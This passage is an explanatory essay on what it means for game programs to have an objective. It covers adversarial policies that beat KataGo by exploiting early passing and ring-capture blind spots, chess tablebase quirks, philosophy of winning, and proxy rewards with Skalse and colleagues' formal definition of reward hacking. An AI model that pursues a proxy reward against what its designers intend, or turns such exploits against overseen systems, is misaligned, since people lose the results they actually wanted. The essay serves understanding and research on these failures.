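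Tromp and Taylor hoped that Go clubs would adopt their rules, and did not mean to invent a different game. A comment below the rules lets players agree on dead stones after two passes, while after four the board is scored as it stands. Taylor considered the ten rules the "real" ones and the rest a matter of convenience for human players. The American rules also have an ending in which every remaining stone counts as alive, but the British Go Association's *Our Interpretation of AGA Rules* reserves it for the abnormal case where the players disagree and both refuse to play on.

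If both players are careful, then, the two methods nearly always produce the same winner. They come apart when somebody passes too soon.

### An opponent that amateurs can beat

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a way to make KataGo do that. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from the adversary's moves. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict replies during its search, but it could not look inside the network.

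The adversary learned to take a small corner of the board, leave the rest to KataGo and scatter weak stones there. KataGo's network estimated a high chance of winning, and KataGo passed while those stones were still on the board. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. As in the small example, the adversary scored its corner, while KataGo scored nothing for the empty points that its opponent's stones could reach.

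The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, a setting in which KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. The adversary had found a particular mistake that KataGo makes rather than a better way to play Go, and it loses to human amateurs, who capture its stones.

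Even a small search nearly removes the mistake. When KataGo searched eight visits per move, the adversary still won 88% of the games if it simulated KataGo's whole search, but only 15% if it used the prediction from the network alone, which takes less compute. Eight visits is around the most this attack can beat.

### Whether KataGo had won

Many Go players objected that KataGo had won these games. The opponent's scattered stones were hopeless, and if it had disputed this, it would have had to play on and lose them. *Pass attack*, a page on the researchers' website, concedes that KataGo was "in a way" right to be confident, because it could easily have captured most of the stones. Some critics gave KataGo credit for passing when a considerate human would have.

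Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was playing by. KataGo has optional features for playing against humans, including one that encourages it to pass when a game is nearly over, but the researchers had turned them off. The network receives the rule set as an input, and the set they used was at least as common in its training as any other. Wu estimated its share of the training games at a few percent, or at 10% or perhaps 20% when including rule sets that differ only in ways that do not matter here.

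A more precise objection was that KataGo had trained on a modified version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which removes some dead stones automatically, and not on the pure rules. If the modified version would have removed the adversary's stones, KataGo was playing correctly for the goal it had learned, and the researchers had changed the goal. But the researchers also used the modified version, so the dispute depends on which stones it removes.

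KataGo's published rules remove stones inside the opponent's pass-alive territory. A group of stones is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn. An enclosed area is pass-alive territory if every group around it is pass-alive and at most one point inside it is not next to one of those groups.

White's wall in the small example fails this test because, if White kept passing, Black could fill the five points immediately to the right of the wall and capture it. The modified rule therefore leaves the dead stone on the board, and Black still wins by 11 to 5. If White also had stones on both right-hand points of the second and fourth rows, they would divide White's area into three separate spaces, and Black could never fill them all. The rule would then remove the dead stone, and White would win by 15 to 10.

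KataGo passed before its own large area was secure in this sense, so the modified rule did not remove the adversary's stones, and KataGo lost by the rule it had trained on. It stopped passing this early once its search was large enough to consider the opponent's pass and the count that would follow. This also suggests that KataGo was not following the human convention, because looking further ahead would then have given it no reason to stop.

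The fault was therefore in the network's estimates, much as in the earlier chess examples. Training on a mixture of rules may have contributed. When KataGo trains with Japanese-style scoring, two passes lead to extra phases in which the players can capture dead stones without losing points, so passing early does no harm. A network that did not distinguish sharply between the rule sets could also pass early in games where doing so loses. This is a guess, but it would explain why KataGo made this particular mistake.

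The critics are still right about the game as people play it. Two human players looking at the final board would say KataGo had won, but the adversary wins under Tromp-Taylor scoring. The formal rule determines a winner for every board. It was designed to agree with human players on the assumption that nobody would pass while a necessary capture remained, but KataGo without search did pass in that situation.

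### A repair with its own exception

To block the attack, Wang and colleagues did not let KataGo pass unless its only legal moves were inside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

The ban created a new weakness in positions with a seki, a standoff where whichever player moves first loses stones. Both players should leave a seki alone, and sometimes the only way to do that is to pass. In one position the researchers show, ordinary KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the version with the ban has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5. They discovered the problem when another adversary learned to set up such positions.

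KataGo's developers later changed the search itself. According to the release notes for version 1.12.4, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, KataGo now distinguishes better between rules that require players to capture dead stones and human-like rules that do not. This addresses the problem more directly than a ban on passing, because whether a pass is safe depends on how the game will be scored.

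### Losing by anyone's rules

Wang and colleagues next trained an adversary against the version of KataGo that could not pass early. This adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It won 97.3% against ordinary KataGo with the same search, so the ban on early passing did not cause the losses. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

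This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. The scoring method doesn't affect the result, because KataGo loses the stones and human players would agree that it has lost the game.

The adversary still loses to amateurs, but people can learn its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, lists five more strong Go programs that lose to the same kind of attack,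 including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon won almost nothing, but new versions of it succeeded. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and a defence of their own, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. Each row below shows the result of an adversary trained against the defended program or a close relative of it:

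| Defended program | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

After those nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the attacks still used rings, only in different shapes. These variations look alike to a human and are about equally easy to answer. Tseng and colleagues also trained another adversary using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits.

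In one attack that does not involve rings, the adversary arranges a position where KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, which lets the adversary rescue a group that had been dead. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo had trained with the rule against repetition, and one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Supplying a rule to a network therefore does not guarantee that the network will use it in the rare position where the rule decides the game.

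All the programs known to be vulnerable used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspect self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may rarely encounter such rings. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) combines the two kinds of network. It reports a higher win rate on the full-sized board, 60.9% against 53.6%, and better handling of circular patterns. KataGo gained support for transformers in 2026. These designs may well help, but earlier defences also looked successful until somebody trained a new adversary against them.

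### Endgame tables and the fifty-move rule

For decades, programmers deliberately left the fifty-move rule out of most chess tablebases. These tablebases recorded who would win if play could continue indefinitely.

One example is the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. Players long believed that the knight's side could hold some of these positions as a fortress. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated that the bishops usually win, but that capturing the knight can take 66 moves. There are no pawns to move and nothing else to capture before then, so the defender can claim a draw after 50 moves. The table lists such a position as won, though in a tournament it is drawn with correct play. Chess programmers call this a cursed win for the stronger side and a blessed loss for the defender.

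An engine that relied on the older tables could give up a real win for a draw. Stockfish scores a tablebase win above any estimate. Suppose it could either keep a position it evaluates at +8, where it would almost certainly win, or exchange pieces into a cursed win. If the table listed the cursed win only as "won", the engine would choose the exchange, and the defender could claim a draw.

Stockfish now uses Ronald de Man's Syzygy tables, released in 2013, which avoid this by storing five results: win, cursed win, draw, blessed loss and loss. With its standard settings, Stockfish's search scores a cursed win only two units above a draw, or about 1/200 of a pawn. Even that small bonus is useful because, under FIDE's laws, a player has to claim the draw after 50 moves, and the game ends automatically only after 75. A defender who never claims the draw can still lose the knight on move 66.

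The five results are also not enough on their own, because they assume that the count toward the fifty-move limit has just restarted. Suppose the next capture in a won ending is 30 half-moves away, but the players have already used 80 of the 100 half-moves allowed. The count would reach 100 before the capture, so the game would be a draw even though the table lists an ordinary win. During its search, Stockfish therefore uses these results only immediately after a capture or pawn move.

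FIDE has also changed the limit. For a few years around 1990 it allowed 75 moves in the two-bishop ending and several others, then returned to 50 for all of them. A win that needed 66 moves in one of these endings became possible and then impossible again, although the rules for how the pieces move had not changed.

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may usually consult engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets a player claim the result that a tablebase gives, even if the win would take longer than the fifty-move rule allows. The rule exists to stop players from prolonging a game without making progress, so it isn't needed when a tablebase can settle the game at once. Stockfish has a setting that makes it count these cursed wins as full wins. A correspondence player who forgets to change it may see a score of almost zero in a position that they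 could claim as a win.

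## What winning means to the people who play

A correspondence player who sees Stockfish give a score near zero to a position that can be claimed as a win can correct the setting, because the player knows which results the federation counts as wins and wants one of them. Long before an engine beat a world champion, philosophers were asking what it means to know what counts as winning and to want to win. Their answers give the best case that an engine lacks the objective of its game, although several of them were not writing about engines.

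### What a list of results leaves out

In his 1959 paper "Truth", the British philosopher Michael Dummett argued that a formal description of chess leaves out the essential fact that each player tries to win. Such a description gives the legal moves and sorts the final positions into wins, losses and draws. Dummett imagined a variant in which both players try to get their own king checkmated. The board, the moves and the final positions are the same as in chess, so the same description fits both games and the same theorems hold. For example, a king and queen can force checkmate against a lone king. A chess player can use that fact to win, but it is useless in the variant, where the player with the queen is trying not to give checkmate.

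In an engine, terminal values label the final positions and also direct the search, so if a programmer reversed them all, the engine would play the variant. Dummett's formal description only labels the final positions, so a working engine has something that the description lacks. The question is whether maximising a value is the same as trying to win.

Lorini (2014), in *Meta-institutional Concepts*, argues that the rules of chess presuppose the concept of victory, and that nobody can play chess without it. FIDE's laws define checkmate completely and make it the way to win, without explaining what winning is. Checkmate means nothing in football, but winning means the same there as in chess, even though players achieve it differently.

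His main evidence is a thought experiment that the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer published in 1969. A traveller in a country called Ruritania watches two men in elaborate clothes move chess pieces according to the rules while a crowd looks on anxiously. When White gives checkmate, everyone is relieved, and both men join in the congratulations. The traveller later offers his host a game, and the host is horrified. The moves are a yearly rite for finding out the will of the gods, and nobody wins or loses. Checkmate by White means good crops, and checkmate by Black means trouble.

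Lorini also cites a real case from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. After the Gahuku-Gama people of New Guinea learned football, they played matches for several days, until each side had as many wins as losses. A player who cared only about winning the next match would have spoiled the series.

These cases show convincingly that rules about moves and results do not settle what people use them for. They are less convincing on whether a player needs the concept of victory. The Ruritanian priests lack the concept, but they also make no attempt to win. An engine may lack it too, but it chooses every move by where the move leads, so comparing it with the priests cannot settle whether it needs the concept to play.

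### Reaching checkmate and winning

In *The Elements of Sport*, Bernard Suits (1973), who wrote the best-known definition of a game, lists three things that a long-distance runner might want: to take part in the race, to win it, and to cross the finish line ahead of the others. A runner who cuts across the infield can cross the line first without winning. Suits calls crossing the line first the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game, because anyone can describe it without mentioning the game. Winning is the lusory goal, and it requires reaching the prelusory goal by permitted means. He used the same terms in *The Grasshopper* (1978). In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reproduces, he adds that the goal of taking part does not strictly belong to the game.

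In chess, the prelusory goal is a position in which the opposing king is under attack and cannot escape. A player could produce this position by moving a rook while the opponent is out of the room, but this would not win the game. To win, the player has to reach it by legal moves. Suits thought that playing also requires what he called the lusory attitude. The player knowingly accepts rules that make the goal harder to reach, and does so because there would be no game without them.

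The attitude explains why a cheat does not win. Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, describes a poker player who goes home richer because someone at the table repaid a debt. This player has not won at poker. A player who cheats to take the pot has stopped trying to win and is trying to get money instead. *The Grasshopper* uses the term "trifler" for someone who makes only legal moves but ignores the goal of the game, such as a chess player who might be trying to get six pieces to the far side of the board.

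Stockfish tests for checkmate and chooses moves that lead to it, so it is not a trifler, and it makes only legal moves, so it is not a cheat. But it never considers an illegal move, so it never passes up an easier way to reach checkmate, as a runner passes up a shortcut by staying on the track. It follows the rules without accepting them, so by Suits's definition it is not playing a game and cannot aim at winning one, however reliably it aims at checkmate. This fits the view that an engine has a formal objective but does not understand why some final positions count as wins.

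Other philosophers dispute the definition. *On the Concept of a Game* argues that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. Vossen (2008), in *Chess is Not a Game*, argues that a particular game of chess has a prelusory goal but the idea of the game does not. Hickson (2022), in *Illusory checkmates*, denies that chess has a prelusory goal, because before people had played chess, nobody could know that any checkmate was achievable.

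Hickson's objection matters most for engines. Someone who has never heard of golf can see that a ball is in a hole, but nobody can recognise a checkmate without knowing how the pieces move. A program that detects checkmate therefore contains much more of chess than a sensor in a golf hole contains of golf. There is still a gap between passing the test for checkmate and winning, but it is smaller than the example of the race suggests.

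### The chess room

The American philosopher John Searle applied ideas of this kind to Deep Blue. His book *Speech Acts* (1969) distinguished rules that regulate an existing activity from rules that create a new one. People could drive before there were rules about which side of the road to use, but nobody could give checkmate before there were rules of chess. In *I Married a Computer*, a 1999 essay in The New York Review of Books, Searle denied that Deep Blue had taken part in the activity that the rules of chess create. Kasparov consciously studied the board, planned, and no doubt thought about what victory and defeat would mean, while Searle wrote that "nothing remotely like it" happened inside Deep Blue.

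Searle gave two reasons. The first is that Deep Blue's symbols stood for chess pieces only because people used them that way. The machine would have run the same way if they had stood for baseball plays or dance steps. The second is a thought experiment. A man who does not know chess sits in a locked room and receives symbols that, unknown to him, describe chess positions. He looks up a reply in a rule book and passes it out. If the book is good enough, he wins games, and people outside conclude that he understands chess. He does not, and Searle argued that no computer can understand chess just by running such a program.

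The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book Searle was reviewing, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He argued that the man is only one part of the system and that the understanding belongs to the whole, just as Kurzweil understood English although none of his neurons did. Searle replied that neither the man nor the whole system has any way of getting from the symbols to what they mean. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had already answered critics of this kind in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), where he compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings.

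Chess is an awkward subject for Searle's argument because so little of it lies outside the symbols. Unlike the Chinese word for rain, a knight refers to nothing beyond the game, and any object can serve as one if it starts on the right square and moves in the right way. Suits points out that people can play chess by post. If the man in Searle's room studied his rule book long enough, he could work out how every piece moves and which patterns end the session. He might then know as much about the board as a chess player does, but he would still not know that he was playing a game or that one of the endings was a win.

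Suppose the people outside also pay the man ten pounds whenever a session ends with a particular symbol, which marks checkmate by his side. He now has a reason to aim for that symbol, can get better at producing it, and will be disappointed when he fails. But he is trying to get a symbol and ten pounds, and doesn't know that he is beating people at chess. A conscious person can therefore pursue the result that counts as a win without understanding it as one. This example supports the view that an engine lacks understanding better than Searle's own version does, because it does not depend on what machines can be conscious of.

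Searle himself made the stronger claim that if the symbols mean nothing to Deep Blue, it has no aim in chess at all, and calling it a player describes how people use it. He wrote that the real competition was between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers. On this view, Kasparov's opponents did want to win, though none of the engineers could have beaten him at the board.

### Minding about the result

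John Haugeland, another American philosopher, gave a different explanation in his 1979 paper "Understanding Natural Language". He wrote that "computers don't give a damn", and argued that programs failed to understand ordinary stories because understanding them takes someone for whom things can go well or badly.

Haugeland later applied a related idea to chess in *Having Thought* (1998), arguing that playing chess includes a commitment to the game's standards. If a rook seems to have jumped over a pawn, a player has to respond, for example by checking the board, objecting, or refusing to go on. A chess engine searches whatever position the interface sends, so if its opponent's missing rook reappeared between moves, it would reply to the new position. Programmers could add a check for impossible changes, and many chess interfaces have one. Haugeland would presumably answer that the programmers,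 not the engine, would then be insisting on the rules.

The Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* describes Kasparov in 1999, still shouting that a machine could not beat him, and observes that Deep Blue had caused a torment it could never suffer itself. Lawson (2012), in *The Swindler and the Swindled*, thinks that chess players need such feelings to play their best, and that they must "mind desperately" about winning because caring much less would weaken their motivation.

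Lawson's remark explains why people need to care, but it also implies that an engine doesn't need to. A bored grandmaster looks at fewer variations, while Stockfish searches for as long as its settings allow, whatever is at stake. Haugeland's argument has to be that caring makes a goal the player's own, whether or not it improves the moves. On his view an engine has no goals of its own, which again supports the claim that it has no objective at all.

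C. Thi Nguyen's *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) distinguishes achievement play, in which people play because they value winning, from striving play, in which they adopt the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. For example, two striving players who enjoy evenly matched games at home may both avoid reading a strategy guide, because the one who read it would win every time and spoil the fun. Achievement players would read the guide because it would help them win.

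He supports the distinction with what he calls stupid games, such as Twister, in which players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until somebody falls over. Falling is the funny part, but only if the players are really trying to stay up. While playing, they must want to succeed, although they would be disappointed if everyone did.

So a person can adopt the aim of winning for an hour and then drop it. This makes human players look a little more like engines, which also get their goal at the start of the game and don't need it afterwards. But a person keeps their reason for playing throughout the game, so a striving player who starts to find the struggle miserable can suggest another game or a weaker opponent. An engine has no further purpose that its terminal values serve, so it has no reason to change them. Nguyen was writing about people, but his account suggests that engines lack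 a reason for wanting to win, though they may pursue the win in much the same way.

### The argument in premises

None of these philosophers gave the following argument in exactly this form, but together they provide everything it needs:

1. To have the objective of a game, a player must treat some result of it as winning.
2. To treat a result as winning, a player must grasp or care about a practice in which that result counts as a win.
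3. Engines neither grasp nor care about any such practice.
4. Therefore, engines do not have the objective of the games they play.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the word "treat" has two senses. In a weak sense, an engine treats checkmate as winning because it ranks checkmate above every other result and chooses its moves accordingly. It can do that without understanding any practice, so in this sense premise 2 is false. In a stronger sense, treating a result as winning means thinking of it as a win. Premise 2 is then very plausible, but premise 1 needs a defence, because creatures often have objectives they cannot describe. A cat has the objective of catching a mouse and presumably has no concept of success. Anyone who uses the argument has to keep to one sense throughout.

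The easiest case is a child who knows only how the pieces move, and not that the game can end. The child takes a queen because it is the prettiest piece. No result counts as winning for this child, even in the weak sense, and few people would say that the child has the objective of chess. This supports premise 1. Shannon's random player lacks the objective for the same reason, since it also made legal moves without any purpose.

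ImperialViolet (2002), a blog post replying to Searle, asks when a child with a rule book starts "to really play chess". Part of the answer is that a child can start trying to trap the king as soon as a parent explains that trapping it wins. One sentence is enough because the child has already won and lost at other games, and the concept carries over, much as Lorini describes. Before hearing the sentence, the child had the concept of winning but no aim in chess, whereas Stockfish has a ranking of results but no concept of winning. The concept and the aim can therefore exist separately, so showing that an engine lacks the concept does not show that it lacks the aim.

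Premise 2 is harder to judge for a younger child who has never played a competitive game but loves trapping the king and tries to do it every time. Some people would say that the child has the objective of chess but hasn't yet learned what it is called. Others would say that the child has a hobby of trapping kings. The moves would be the same in either case, so these people disagree about how to use the word "objective".

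### A professional who plays for money

Premise 2 also conflates understanding what winning is with caring about it. A professional who dislikes chess and plays only for money knows exactly what a win is, but doesn't care about winning for its own sake. This player tries to win when the prize goes to the winner, but will knowingly lose if somebody secretly offers more money for a loss.

As long as the prize depends on winning, this player seems to have the objective of the game, so caring about chess for its own sake is unnecessary. Suits's 1973 paper allows for this, since it treats the hope of a cash prize as separate from the attitude that playing requires. But his 1967 definition requires players to accept the rules solely because doing so makes the activity possible, and someone who accepts them to earn a living seems to have another reason. Nguyen, like the 1973 paper, allows for the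 professional, as an achievement player who values winning for what it brings.

A defender of premise 2 could reply that the professional does care about winning, as a means of paying the rent, whereas an engine has no further goal that a win would serve. But having a further goal cannot be a general requirement, because some people want nothing beyond the win. The defender then has to rely on Haugeland's view that a goal belongs only to someone for whom things can go well or badly. That view may be right, but it isn't specific to games, since it would also imply that a self-driving car doesn't have the objective of reaching its destination.

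The requirement to grasp a practice is more specific and fits the earlier evidence better. The man in the chess room cared about his ten pounds but did not know what winning was. The professional can recognise a win by agreement, object to a cheat, and adjust when organisers announce that a draw will count as a loss. An ordinary engine does these things only if somebody has programmed it to. If Premise 3 is about grasping a practice, it therefore holds for Stockfish and AlphaZero. It needs a separate argument for language models, which can discuss what a game is for.

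### Predicting an engine from its aims

Daniel Dennett's 1971 paper "Intentional Systems" used a chess computer as its main example. An observer could predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but both methods are far too laborious to use during a game. The practical method, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position and the rules, then work out the best move and expect the computer to play it. Dennett held that if this method works reliably, the computer wants to win in the only sense in which anything has desires, and nothing more is needed behind the behaviour.

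A stone could pass such a test too easily, since anyone can say that it wants to stay where it is and correctly predict that it will. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett considered a similar example, a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He ruled it out because attributing this belief and desire to the lectern tells people nothing they did not already know about lecterns. Attributing beliefs and desires to a chess engine is much more useful, because it lets people predict moves, such as a queen sacrifice that forces mate, that few could work out from the code.

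A desire can predict a program's moves without appearing anywhere in its code. Dennett reported a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. No line of the program stated this, but the description fit its moves well. By Dennett's standard, even Leela playing without search wants to win, because that desire predicts its moves.

Researchers have since formalised this kind of test mathematically. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues used Bayes' rule to compare two explanations of a system's behaviour, as a fixed mechanism or as an agent pursuing a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues asked how much a proposed goal helps to predict a player's choices. To allow for imperfect players that still have a goal, they took each average level of success a player could reach and found the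 most random way of choosing moves that would reach it. They then identified which of these ways best predicts the actual player's choices and measured how much better it does than a uniform guess.

Take a position with four legal moves, one of which gives checkmate, and suppose the proposed goal is checkmate. The measure, in bits, is

Σ π(m) · log₂( p(m) / (1/4) )

where the sum covers the four moves, π(m) is the probability that the player chooses move m, and p(m) is the probability that the best model gives it. A player who always gives checkmate scores log₂ 4 = 2. The other rows of the table assume that the player spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other moves:

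| How often the player gives checkmate | Goal-directedness in bits |
|---|---|
| Always | 2.00 |
| Half the time | 0.21 |
| One time in four, as at random | 0 |
| Never | 0.42 |

A player who never gives checkmate scores higher than one who gives it half the time. This follows from the definition, because the family of models covers every level of success a player could reach, and the model that always avoids checkmate predicts the first player's moves better than a uniform guess does. For the same reason, counting checkmate as −1 instead of +1 would leave every number in the table unchanged. The score measures how well checkmate explains the moves, so an observer has to look at which model fits to learn whether the player is seeking checkmate or avoiding it. Dummett made a similar complaint about the formal description of chess, which also fits players with opposite aims.

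The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. If any function counts as a goal, a machine that always plays the same sequence of moves gets the highest possible score for the goal of playing exactly that sequence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a serious worry for a system whose goal nobody knows, but less so for Stockfish, because its programmers wrote down what each final position is worth, which gives observers a good reason to test that goal.

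These tests are strong evidence that engines have an objective. They are weaker evidence that engines understand winning, because a careful observer would not attribute a desire to win to them. In an Armageddon game, where a draw counts as a win for Black, an unmodified Stockfish playing White will still repeat moves for a draw. An observer would therefore predict its moves better by assuming that it wants a high result on a scale where a draw is worth half a point.

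A grandmaster who didn't know the rule might do the same. Once someone explains it, we can predict both the new moves and the complaint to the organisers by assuming that the grandmaster wants to win the contest. The same assumption about Stockfish keeps leading to wrong predictions until somebody changes the code. By Dennett's standard, the engine therefore has a narrower desire than the grandmaster, and this conclusion doesn't depend on consciousness.

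Searle would say that this describes only how observers find it useful to talk. In his terms, the engine's desire is relative to the observer, unlike Kasparov's, which was a fact about Kasparov. A chess game could not settle the disagreement, because both philosophers expect the same moves.

### Reversing the sign

Suppose a programmer removes the minus sign from Stockfish's checkmate score, −32,000 + n, and changes nothing else, so that checkmate becomes a very good result for the player who suffers it. The evaluation function still favours extra material and a safe king, so for most of a game the engine plays normal, excellent chess, and an observer who assumes it wants to win predicts its moves well. But once checkmate comes within range of its search, the engine avoids giving it. With a queen and a rook against a lone king, it avoids every mating move until the game is drawn. If its own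 king is in danger, it heads for the checkmate and shows its user a winning score.

A person who played like this would seem to be joking or to have lost their mind. No part of the engine could detect a problem. The estimates favour one result and the terminal values another, and the search combines them as it combines any other numbers. This supports the view that Stockfish does not understand checkmate as the point of the game, since a player who did would notice the conflict. Unmodified Stockfish may still have an objective, however. Changing one sign turned a program that reliably gives checkmate into one that avoids it, so the sign must have been helping to direct the play.

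If the programmer also reverses the estimates, the conflict disappears and the engine becomes a strong player of Dummett's variant. The same program plays to win in a tournament for that variant and plays to lose in an ordinary tournament, though its code and moves could be identical in both. So nothing inside the program determines whether it is aiming at victory or defeat.

A human player's aim does not depend on the event in this way. If Schwyzer's traveller had sat down at the Ruritanian board and mistaken the rite for a match, he would have been trying to win, though there was nothing to win. He could have made that mistake because he would have had a belief about what the event was. The reversed engine has no belief about the event, and the people who enter it in a tournament have to know which game it is for.

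## The same gap in other optimising systems

Anyone who enters an engine in a tournament has to check that its values fit the contest. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) thought machines outside games would need the same check, and he used game-playing programs to explain why. Some checkers programs of the time used their past games to adjust the weights in their evaluation functions, fitting them to the games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat its author, often with tactics the author had not foreseen.

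Wiener expected people to use learning machines in nuclear war. A machine could not learn this from experience, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, in which somebody decides what counts as victory. Wiener warned that if those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He also described a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. He concluded that if a machine acts too fast for people to interrupt it, they should be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Speed matters because people analysing a game with an engine can reject a bad suggestion, but not a move the machine has already made.

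### Proxy and true reward

Researchers now describe Wiener's problem using two reward functions. A reward function assigns numbers to what a program does, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, sometimes with an element of chance. The true reward, R, measures what people care about, while the proxy, R′, is what the program learns to maximise. For a policy π, J(π) and J′(π) are the expected totals of R and R′. Training searches for a policy with a high J′, and the people who set it up hope J will be high too.

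People use proxies partly because they often can't measure what they want. Even when they can, as Booth, Knox and colleagues point out, the exact measure may be 1 for success and 0 for everything else, which is hard to learn from. Designers therefore often replace it with rewards for smaller steps. Chess engines similarly have a result at the end of the game and an evaluation function for the positions before it.

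Suppose a programmer wants a chess program to score well against an average club player, but rewards it only for the pieces it captures, using Shannon's values. These figures are invented:

| Policy | Material captured per game (R′) | Average score per game (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 5 | 0.00 |
| Plays like a beginner | 15 | 0.15 |
| Plays like a strong club player | 24 | 0.65 |
| Plays like a master | 28 | 0.95 |
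| Captures everything, never gives checkmate | 39 | 0.50 |

In the first four rows, policies that capture more also score more, so a programmer who tested only those would think R′ is an excellent measure of skill. The last policy takes everything except the king. It gets no points for checkmate, so it moves its pieces around until the game is a draw. The program could get more than 39 points by letting a black pawn promote to a queen and then capturing the queen, which is worth 9 points instead of 1.

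Shannon's program also counts material, but he assigned the king such a large value that the program will not win another pawn instead of playing a checkmate it has found.

### How strict a safe proxy has to be

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, with

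J′(π₁) > J′(π₂) and J(π₁) < J(π₂)

Switching from π₂ to π₁ then improves the proxy but makes the true result worse. In the table, capturing everything and playing like a master are two such policies. If no such policies exist, the proxy and the true objective are an unhackable pair, and raising the proxy never makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner values it half as much. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner's values form an unhackable pair. Sets of rooms that differ only in the kitchen get the same proxy score, but a set with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner.

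The pair of rewards is unhackable only if the robot's choices involve no chance. Suppose the robot can toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else. Its expected reward is 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's measure. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. The pair is therefore hackable, because switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy reward while leaving the owner worse off.

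Skalse and colleagues' main result is that this happens in general. If the program may use any policy, including ones that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value. (The same holds if the true reward is the constant one.)

The proof is short for programs that can pick a whole plan at random before they start. It begins with an unhackable pair of rewards, neither of them constant, a policy that is best under both, and a policy that is worst under both. A mixture follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise steadily from lowest to highest. Any other policy π therefore equals the mixture at some λ = α under the true reward and at some λ = β under the proxy. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than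 π under one reward and worse under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose each action from the current situation alone. It still holds when only policies close to the best are considered, or only those that involve very little chance. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

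The value of a draw in chess shows the same effect. Ordinary chess scoring and football scoring agree on which move is better whenever the results are certain, but they disagree about moves A and B in the table for Armageddon games, so they are a hackable pair.

The theorem shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will find one, so it is less alarming than it may seem. The definition of hackable also covers harmless cases. A dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable because the robot could in principle solve climate change instead, which would score low on the proxy but be worth a great deal.

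*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, under which a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns a lower true reward than an existing base policy, such as typical human driving. This is closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking, but the result depends on the choice of base policy. In the chess table, capturing everything scores 0.50, which is worse than a strong club player but better than a beginner, so the proxy is hackable relative to the club player but not the beginner.

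### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

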